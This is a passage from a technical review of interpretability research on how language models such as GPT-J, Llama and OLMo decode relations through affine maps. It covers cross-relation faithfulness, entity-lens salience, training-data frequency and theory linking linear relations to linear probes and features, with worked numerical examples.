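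Finally, a control task would show how much each decoder can achieve by itself. One version shuffles the objects among a relation's subjects, which keeps the frequency of each answer but breaks its link to the subject. No decoder should then beat the most common answer on new subjects. A second version keeps the true pairs but replaces s with the subject's raw token vectors, as the CLIP study did with its list of words. The results would support a nonlinear decoder if it beat the affine map on new companies at the middle layer, and by clearly more than it did on the raw vectors. This lead should also persist when both decoders are fitted on more subjects, because an affine map that catches up with more data only lacked examples.

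## Whether a fitted map describes the relation or the subject

The affine model of a relation requires only that one W and one b reproduce the answers for that relation's subjects. A map that sends GPT-J's state for "France" to "Paris", and does equally well for most other countries, meets this requirement, but it may not be GPT-J's representation of "capital of". The same W might also serve other relations, or it might only amplify whatever the network already associates with each country. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities.

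### Maps applied to other relations' subjects

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applies each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. For the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, this gives a 47-by-47 grid of scores in GPT-J, and the diagonal shows how each map scores on its own relation. The paper calls these scores faithfulness, but they measure how often a map's output matches the true answer.

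Several scores off the diagonal exceed 0.7, some for trivial reasons. For example, the map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

To study the overlap, Christ and colleagues assembled 79 relations, many of which ask for the same kind of answer. High scores now form blocks in the grid. The maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic score about 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map scores higher on characteristics than the characteristics map does. Maps that give the country of a landmark and the country of a language also work on each other's subjects, as do maps for the antonyms of adjectives and nouns. The grids for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B have similar blocks. They conclude that the maps extract coarse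 properties, such as "country of X", rather than the specific link between a subject and its object.

The gender block is weak evidence for this, because a map can ignore the subject and still do well when there are only two answers. The grid has no baseline for always giving the most common answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* offers a check for the extreme case, in which the network itself gives nearly the same answer to every input. With entropy H scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

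1 − H(average of the answer distributions) + average of H(each distribution).

The score equals 1 if the network's output distribution is the same for every input, and 0 if the network is certain of its answer for every input and its answers are evenly spread across the options. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 when classifying sentences as fact or opinion. A map with W = 0, which gives the same output for every input, would nearly match the model on this task while describing neither the relation nor the subject.

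Some of the blocks that Christ and colleagues expected did not appear. The maps for relations about age, such as the name of a young animal and the age at which a famous person died, did not work on each other's subjects. The gender relations all had the answers "man" and "woman", but they split into two groups, one about roles and one about people's names. A property that seems like one thing to a person may therefore need several maps.

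These results count against the idea that each matrix holds the meaning of one relation, but not against the affine model, because a map that works on two relations is still an affine map for each of them.

### Many matrices from a few shared ones

If maps overlap, it should be possible to store them together in much less space. Christ and colleagues tested this with tensor networks, which build large arrays of numbers by multiplying small ones. In their simpler design, the matrix for relation r is a weighted sum of K shared matrices:

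W_r = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c_K M_K.

The weights c come from a vector for the relation, and the matrices M are the same for all relations. Each M reduces the subject state to a small number of coordinates, then expands the result. With eight shared matrices and 100 coordinates on each side, the whole collection has about 932,000 parameters, compared with about 788 million for 47 separate matrices.

Tensor networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than 47 separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. But the tensor networks trained on the true answers for many subjects, while each Jacobian map used only eight subjects. The results on subjects that Christ and colleagues held out are more informative. Over the 79 relations, the tensor networks averaged 0.42 on these subjects, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. They beat that baseline on 49 relations, matched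 it on 8 and fell below it on 22. Relations can therefore share matrices, but the shared matrices give only a modest advantage over always giving the most common answer.

Christ and colleagues also held out whole relations from training and tested whether the tensor network could produce each one's map from its vector alone. It succeeded only when the held-out relation was so similar to a training relation that their maps were interchangeable, as the property reading predicts.

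Arithmetic was an exception. On 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", maps for unseen relations averaged 0.96. A map that extracted only a coarse property could not score this high, because 13 must lead to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3".

The arithmetic result does not show that the matrix encodes the relation, however, because the tensor networks produce b as well as W. Suppose the number n has the state (n, 1), the token for t has the unembedding vector (t, −t²/2), and "plus m" adds the offset (m, 0). The score of t is then

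t(n + m) − t²/2,

which is largest at t = n + m. One matrix, here the identity, serves every addition and subtraction, and only the offset changes.

### What each map does better than the others

The main argument against the property reading is that most maps still score best on their own relation. On the original 47 relations, the grid is nearly diagonal. If the maps extracted only broad properties, a relation's own map would score no better on it than the others in its block.

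Most of the grid can't settle this, because it compares unrelated relations, such as past tenses and capitals, where a map fitted to one wouldn't be expected to work on the other. Comparisons between relations that share subjects are more useful, but they can mislead when the answers overlap. The relations for capitals and largest cities have 18 countries in common, and in nine of these the capital is also the largest city. A perfect map for capitals would therefore score 50% on largest cities for those 18 countries, even if the two relations shared nothing inside the network.

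Hernandez and colleagues provide a clearer example. They applied two maps to the same activations from the text "Bill Bradley was a". The map for sports gave high scores to the sport he played, and the map for universities gave high scores to the university he attended. Since the activations were the same, the difference must come from the maps. Either W or b could be responsible, and the grid doesn't show which, because Christ and colleagues always moved the two together.

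### A readout that never sees the relation

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether one can predict a map's faithfulness without using the relation at all. Their tool, the entity lens, starts from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For a country, they put eight other countries into this prompt and computed the Jacobian Jᵢ from each one's state sᵢ to the final activation. For a new country with state s, the lens gives

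mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Applying the unembedding to this vector ranks every token in the vocabulary. They then looked up the rank of the answer that OLMo-3-7B gives to the real question, such as the country's capital. The relation is used only in this last step, to determine which answer to look for.

A city's country typically ranked about 3rd, a country's capital about 7th and a company's CEO about 32,000th. Across 28 relations, the median rank predicted the faithfulness of the Jacobian maps with a rank correlation of 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely to the extent that its answer is salient, meaning that the subject's state already makes it prominent.

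As an independent check of salience, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the true answer appeared. The true country appeared for 96% of cities, but the true father appeared for only 11% of people. Over the 14 relations they could check, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the true answer in its top five.

The number of subjects that share an answer does not explain the link between the lens and faithfulness. Its average ranges from 1 to 189 across relations, but it correlates only weakly with the lens, and controlling for it raises the correlation between the lens and faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.76. It does help explain the errors in the lens's predictions. Maps for a landmark's continent and a name's gender are 24 and 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicts, because they only have to choose among a few answers.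 Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs are 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted, because there are hundreds of answers and nearly every subject has its own.

The number of possible answers probably has its own effect on how faithful a map is. Currencies and CEOs have almost the same lens score, and few subjects share an answer in either relation, but the maps are far more faithful for currencies, which have far fewer possible answers.

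Other results make the salience reading less secure. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For Qwen3 8B, the logit lens did better than the entity lens (0.79 against 0.66), and different neutral prompts gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The lens is also much better at predicting which relations work than which facts do. Within a relation, the correlation between an answer's rank under the lens and its rank under the map had a median of only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to problems in the data, including uninformative first tokens and confused surnames. But if salience were the mechanism, it should operate fact by fact, and the within-relation comparison is the most direct test of that so far.

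A result from *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* suggests that how well a linear map fits can depend on how the network processes the question, which the subject's state does not contain. The probe's input is the sentence alone, so rewording the question cannot change it. Yet the probe's match with Gemma's answers fell by about 12.5 points when the question about which language a sentence used was written in Spanish or Italian. For the truth of a statement, Llama's results barely changed between "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No".

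The salience reading does not count against the affine model either, because the entity lens is an affine function of s. The lens uses one matrix for all relations of a given type of subject, so its success suggests that relations may not need separate matrices.

### Exchanging the parts of two maps

Rohweder and colleagues also split maps into their constant vector and the part that depends on the subject, βWs, then combined the constant vector of one relation with the subject-dependent part of another. They chose pairs of relations with the same subjects: capitals and largest cities for 22 countries where these differ, and positions and sports for 24 athletes. The table gives the number of correct answers.

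| Relation | Full map | Matrix from the paired relation | Entity lens in place of βWs | Lens output for a different subject | Constant vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Country's largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Athlete's position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities, the map for capitals still finds as many capitals as with its own.

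A constant vector can distinguish the two relations if "being a capital" is a property of the city, whichever country it belongs to. Suppose the matrix, applied to Australia, adds 3 points to the scores of "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the constant vector for capitals adds 2 points to "Canberra" and "Ottawa". "Canberra" then wins with 5 points, ahead of "Sydney" with 3. If the matrix stays the same but the constant vector instead adds 2 points to "Sydney" and "Toronto", "Sydney" wins.

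This is the fairer translation model, As + b, and it does well on the pairs in this small experiment. It cannot work for every pair, because the proof about weekdays rules out a shared matrix for "comes right before" and "comes right after".

The sharing is also incomplete within countries. When Rohweder and colleagues used the matrix from a prompt about currencies, the maps found only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, about half as many as with their own matrices. The entity lens did about as badly for countries, although it nearly matched the full map for athletes. The lens's results also varied more with the subjects used to estimate the constant vector. Over 500 random choices of these subjects, it got 7 to 20 of the 24 positions right, compared with 17 to 20 for the full map.

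The father and mother relations would be the best test because they share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, but the maps for both fail almost completely, so there are no working maps to exchange.

Editing can also test whether a matrix belongs to one relation. If the matrix W fitted to capitals captures only capitals, an edit computed from it should change a country's capital and leave its currency alone. Ravfogel and colleagues measured both effects in their one-layer transformers and found that edits were selective whenever the vectors were large enough. Those networks learned random facts, so their relations had no common properties for the matrices to capture. Hernandez and colleagues tested edits in GPT-J, but their causality score measures only whether the intended answer changes.

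### Facts that the training text repeats

How well a map fits also depends on the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They used 24 factual relations, two OLMo models with public training data, and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they repeated the measurements at eight points during training. They left out the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

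The main measure was the causality score rather than faithfulness, because a partly trained network often gives the same token for every input, which is easy to match. Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's.

In OLMo-7B, relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average in the training data had causality scores averaging above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held both early and late in training. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps, so high frequency is not strictly necessary for one.

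Frequency may explain salience. If "France" and "Paris" often occur together, training can repeatedly adjust the state at "France" to make "Paris" more likely. But the effect is smaller in the OLMo-3-7B data, where Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness correlated less with the frequency of subject–object pairs (0.46) than with the frequency of the object alone (0.57). They counted whole documents and scored maps by faithfulness, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

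The frequency effect limits the affine model, unlike the property and salience readings. OLMo-3-7B correctly names the capitals of all 22 countries in the exchange experiment. The affine map gives the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the other thirteen, which occur less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gives "Paris". With so few countries, the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, one matrix fits the relation only for better-known countries, and the network does something else for the rest.

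Star constellations may be another such case. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the correct constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. Only 44% of edits worked. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the network recalls these facts.

### Answers about subjects that do not exist

If a map only read facts from the subject's state, it would find none for an invented subject. Lu and colleagues asked models about 200 invented subjects per relation, such as "Tedoso Hall" and the star "Bolo-03459". They told the models to answer with a short phrase, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination and any admission of ignorance as a refusal.

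The linearity score, computed on real subjects, measures how much closer in angle a fitted affine map brings s to o. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a company and its CEO scored 0.62. Models invented answers more often for more linear relations. For example, one model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States.

The same measure predicted what kind of mistakes the models made about real subjects. For more linear relations, wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as "Nike" as the maker of a camera part. For less linear relations, models more often invented names, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. The correlation between linearity and plausible mistakes ranged from 0.75 to 0.82.

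An affine map gives an output for any vector, which may explain why a model can give the right kind of answer without the relevant fact. If the subject's state doesn't contain that fact, the map's constant vector would still favour tokens of the right type, and any clue in the name could decide between them. The kind of answer would then come from the relation, contrary to a pure salience reading.

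Much of the link between linearity and invented answers may come from the number of possible answers. Countries, for example, are easier to guess and easier to fit than CEOs. After Lu and colleagues controlled for a relation's effective number of answers, linearity raised the variance explained only from 61% to 65%, and its effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). It remained significant with other controls, such as the share of the most common answer. Instructions mattered more than either factor. When Lu and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, no model invented answers more than 4% of the time.

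Lu and colleagues present the link as a correlation, and they did not apply the maps to the invented subjects. Applying them would test the explanation directly. If the map for landmarks also gives "United States" for Tedoso Hall, it is faithful to the network even where there is no fact to decode.

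## Linear relations and linear features are different claims

An affine map for "plays the instrument" turns one vector into another, whereas the linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a single feature of its input, such as being in French, as a direction in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

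In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses has its own direction, so one counterexample would refute it. In the weak version, only some features do, and it is hard to say what result would refute that. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear features is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

### Three senses of a linear feature

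Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three things that researchers mean when they call a feature linear:

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the feature have difference vectors with a shared direction, as with "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the feature from an activation.
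- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the feature and leaves unrelated features alone.

For the final layer, the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. The network's probabilities come from dot products between the final activation o and the unembedding vectors u, so

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = o · (u_queen − u_king).

Suppose the difference for each pair equals αv, where v is the same for all pairs and α is a positive number that may vary between pairs. The right-hand side is then α(o · v), so v is a probe direction for gender no matter which pair of words we use.

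The vector that changes only one feature can differ from the vector used to read that feature. Adding a vector m to o raises the logarithm above by α(m · v). Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French versus English. Adding (1, 0) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "reine" more likely relative to "queen", because the dot product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1. Adding (1, −1) changes only gender, because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the language direction.

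Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a single matrix converts every reading direction into the matching steering direction. In this example, that matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For LLaMA-2, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and report that, after this correction, features that can vary independently are at right angles. This is weak evidence for their choice of matrix because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and this kind of transformation can put even features that do not vary independently nearly at right angles.

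The theory covers only the final layer and features with two values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal.

One of the features in the LLaMA-2 experiments was "country to capital". For this feature, the subspace sense is almost the translation model, except that the steps from "France" to "Paris" and from "Japan" to "Tokyo" must have the same direction but can differ in length. The experiments found such a direction for capitals but none for parts and wholes. As with word vectors, this direction need not link each country to its own capital.

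### The formal definition of a linear relation

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, define relational linearity for a text s and a query q, such as "All roads lead to Rome" and "What is the written language?". Let f(s) be the final-layer activation after the text alone and f(s, q) the one after the text and the query. The network represents q linearly if there are one matrix W and one vector b such that, for every text s,

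P f(s, q) = P (W f(s) + b).

The matrix P projects onto a chosen subspace, normally the directions that separate the possible answers, so the equation doesn't constrain the rest of the activation.

This definition is stricter than the affine model of Hernandez and colleagues, which needs to hold only approximately and only for a relation's own subjects. Their model starts from the subject state in the middle of the network, which later layers use. This definition starts from the final-layer activation at "Davis", which no later token uses because no attention follows the last layer. It therefore links two outputs of the network and can hold without any causal connection between them. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* extends the definition to middle layers, where a causal link is possible.

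### From a relation to its probes

If one affine map serves a relation, then every answer has a linear probe. The score of an answer y with unembedding vector u_y is

u_y · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀu_y) · s + u_y · b,

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The right-hand side is a linear probe on s. Its direction is w_y = Wᵀu_y and its constant is u_y · b.

If the matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), b = (1, 0), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (0, 1) for "tuba", then the probe for "trumpet" has direction (2, 0) and constant 1, and the probe for "tuba" has direction (1, 1) and constant 0. For the subject state (0, 5), the probes give 1 and 5, the same scores as multiplying the state by W, adding b and then applying the unembedding.

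Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that, under relational linearity, a probe on f(s) reproduces the network's probabilities over a set of answers, as long as P preserves the differences between those answers' unembedding vectors.

### From probes back to a relation

Now start with separate probes, one for each of k answers. Put the answers' unembedding vectors in the rows of a matrix U and the probe directions in the rows of a matrix Q. A relation map that gives the same scores must satisfy

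UW = Q.

If the rows of U are linearly independent, this has a solution, W = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹Q. The same formula, with the probes' constants in place of Q, gives b.

For example, let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the probe directions be (0, 3) and (2, 1). The first equation makes the first row of W equal to (0, 3). The second makes the two rows add up to (2, 1), so the second row is (2, −2).

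Any set of probes can therefore be stacked into one matrix, however unrelated the probes are. Relations normally have fewer answers than the model has coordinates. GPT-J has 4,096 coordinates, and the relation with the most answers in the data of Hernandez and colleagues has 968. When researchers fix the list of answers in advance, "each answer has a linear probe" and "one affine map serves the relation" are the same claim. The only difference is that the stacked matrix also scores tokens outside the list, and one of those could score highest.

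One claim can hold without the other when there are more answers than dimensions. In the following invented example, each musician's state also works as a probe for that musician's instrument.

| Musician | Subject state | Unembedding vector of the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Trumpeter | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tuba player | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pianist | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Guitarist | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

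With these probes, every musician scores 1 for the right instrument and at most 0 for the others. But no affine map gets all four right. "Trumpet" must score higher than "guitar" for the trumpeter, and "tuba" higher than "piano" for the tuba player. Both require the two coordinates of the output to have a positive sum. The pianist and the guitarist need the reverse rankings, so their sums must be negative. The sum is an affine function of the subject state, so it must be positive at (0, 0), halfway between the trumpeter and the tuba player. But (0, 0) is also halfway between the pianist and the guitarist, so the sum there would have to be negative too, which is impossible.

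The conflict arises only when probes get the top answer right without matching the network's probabilities. If the probes match those probabilities exactly, their scores satisfy every constraint that the unembedding vectors impose, and a suitable W exists even with 50,000 answers.

### Answers that the probes have never met

Unlike a set of probes, a relation map also gives a direction for answers outside the fitting data, but that direction may be wrong.

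Suppose that musicians' states have one coordinate for each instrument, so that trumpeters are at (1, 0, 0), tuba players at (0, 1, 0) and pianists at (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate is then a perfect probe for its instrument. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "trumpet", (0, 1, 0) for "tuba" and (1, 1, 1) for "piano". Stacking the trumpet and tuba probes gives a matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and discards the third. The predicted probe direction for "piano" is then (1, 1, 0), but the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). The matrix also maps every pianist to (0, 0, 0), which gives all three instruments the same score.

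Adding pianists to the data corrects the matrix, since its third row can become (−1, −1, 1), but the matrix would fail again on the next new instrument. Each feature is linear, and so is the relation for any finite list of instruments, but nothing learned from one instrument helps with another. In the network that Ravfogel and colleagues built by hand, the subject's vector instead contains the code for the answer itself, so the matrix that copies this code also works for an answer missing from the fitting data.

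### Weekdays on a circle

Conversely, a relation can be linear even when its underlying feature has no single direction. If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle, the same rotation takes each day to the next.

Moving from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which still scores higher for Thursday than for Friday. The steps between successive days point in seven different directions, so "one day later" is not a linear feature in the subspace sense. As with any cycle, no fixed vector produces the step from each item to the next. Each day does have a probe, as the derivation from W requires, so each day is a linear feature in the measurement sense.

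Lee and colleagues list the weekday circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider the circles compatible with linearity, because each circle lies in a plane, and an invertible matrix maps planes to planes just as it maps lines to lines. The relation is linear whether or not the circles count as linear features.

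### Directions for reading and directions for writing

A relation map gives two directions for each answer. The reading direction is Wᵀu, the probe derived above. The writing direction is W⁻¹(o − b), the subject state that the map would send to the object state o.

Suppose W has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), b = 0, and u and o are both (1, 1). The reading direction is then (4, 1) and the writing direction is (0.25, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.47 between them. Because the map multiplies the first coordinate by 4, a probe must give that coordinate more weight than the second, and an edit needs to change it less.

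Yao and colleagues show that this mismatch is general. If every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix C, the difference between two activations is also multiplied by C, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of C to give the same reading. They prove that the only rule for converting probes into difference vectors that works in all coordinate systems sends every probe to zero. Comparing a probe with a difference vector therefore requires a further choice, such as the matrix that Park and colleagues use. In the example, doubling the first coordinate of the subject state changes the reading direction to (2, 1) and the writing direction to (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.8, although the network computes the same thing.

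Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used writing directions to find features that each pair a relation with an answer, such as "located in the country: France". Like Hernandez and colleagues, they estimated W by averaging Jacobians, in their case over 20 examples, but they estimated it only from prompts that the model answered correctly. They also took the object activations from before the final layer (layer 21 in Llama-2-7b) and averaged them over all the answer's tokens. They then inverted W using only its 192 strongest directions, applied this inverse to o − b for each training example with a given answer, and averaged the results into one vector of length 1.

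To classify a new subject, they chose the answer whose vector had the largest dot product with the subject state. To edit a fact, they subtracted the old answer's vector from the subject's last token at every layer and added the new one's. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They compared the method with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard probe, and with the average subject state for each answer.

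| Method | Llama-2-7b accuracy | Llama-2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, with final layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average subject state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The algebra suggests why the inverted map does better than the average. If o = Ws + b, applying the inverse to o − b gives back s without the directions that W discards, which the relation does not use. The result is the average subject state for that answer with those directions removed. In Llama-2-7b, removing them adds 0.11 to accuracy and 0.23 to causality.

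The SVM's lower causality fits a known weakness of probes. Park and colleagues give the example of a gender probe trained on data in which French texts are mostly about men. The probe could learn to detect French, and editing along its direction would then change the language too. One remedy is to define the feature by the network's own outputs. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) does this for features such as whether a verb is singular or plural. Erasing the resulting subspace removed most of the information about verb number, and editing within the subspace controlled the generated word for at least one concept in two language models.

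Chanin and colleagues show that relation maps are good at finding features, but they do not test whether those maps extend to new answers. Every answer needed at least one training example, which ruled out one-to-one relations such as capitals, where France is the only example for Paris. In principle, the inverted map could also give a direction for an answer outside the training set, given that answer's object state.

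### Networks with identical outputs

Two networks can assign the same next-token probabilities with different activations and unembedding vectors. Suppose a final activation is (4, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (0, 1) for "tuba". If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve it in every unembedding vector, the activation becomes (8, 1) and the vector for "trumpet" becomes (0.5, 0), but the scores are still 4 and 1. In general, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and the unembedding vectors by its inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged.

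Relational linearity survives this change. If f(s, q) = W f(s) + b in the first network, and the second network's activations are g = Mf, then

g(s, q) = MWM⁻¹ g(s) + Mb,

which is again an affine map.

Marconato and colleagues show that if one network meets a diversity condition, a relation is linear either in all networks with the same probabilities and the same number of coordinates as that network, or in none of them. The condition is that the network's final activations span the whole space, and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. The other networks then differ from it only by some matrix M.

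If diversity fails, some directions of the activation affect no probability, and two equivalent networks can have any values along them. Suppose every unembedding vector lies along the first coordinate, so that no score depends on the second. For three texts, let the first coordinate of f(s) be the same and the second be 1, 2 and 3. Let the first coordinate of f(s, q), after the query, also be 1, 2 and 3, so that one matrix can copy the second coordinate of f(s) to the first coordinate of f(s, q). Another network could have 1, 4 and 9 as the second coordinate of f(s) and give identical probabilities. No affine map takes 1, 4 and 9 to 1, 2 and 3, because it would need a slope of 1/3 between the first two points and 1/5 between the last two.

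Their main theorem shows that relational linearity holds in all equivalent networks or in none, provided that the map reads from and writes to only the directions that affect probabilities. This is true even without diversity and for networks with different numbers of coordinates.

The guarantee is weaker for parallel offsets. The unembedding difference between "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one network but not in an equivalent one. Equivalent networks are guaranteed to agree on this only within the subspace that affects probabilities. Within that subspace, the two differences are parallel exactly when log(p(easy)/p(easiest)) is the same multiple of log(p(lucky)/p(luckiest)) in every text.

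With about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates, a real language model probably meets the diversity condition, or comes close. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel offsets when they plot vectors along the directions in which they vary most, which would be unlikely if the irrelevant directions contained large distortions. But the theorem requires a shared vocabulary and identical probabilities for every text, which separately trained networks never have exactly. It therefore doesn't explain why relations that were easy for GPT-J also tended to be easy for GPT-2-XL.

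### What this implies for the translation model

A translation between two final-layer activations is still a translation after the change of coordinates, because MIM⁻¹ = I and only the offset changes. If some directions affect no probability, the relation is certain to remain a translation only within the directions that do, in the projected form Lo = Ls + c. A parallelogram test on whole vectors may then fail because of components that have no effect on the output. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that vector arithmetic works better after a projection, although they chose their directions from attention heads, not from the unembedding.

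The theorem does not cover a subject state from a middle layer, because output probabilities do not determine what the middle layers contain. A network with the same output probabilities could multiply its middle-layer activations by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in a later layer. The coordinate problem therefore arises again, because an affine relation would still be affine after this change, but a translation would generally no longer be a translation.

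Under the translation model, W is the identity, so the probe direction for "Paris" is the unembedding vector of "Paris" in every relation. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and died in Paris. If the prompts begin with the name, no choice of offsets gets all four answers right, for the same reason as with the days before and after a given weekday. With a separate matrix for each relation, "Paris" can have one probe direction as a birthplace and another as a place of death.
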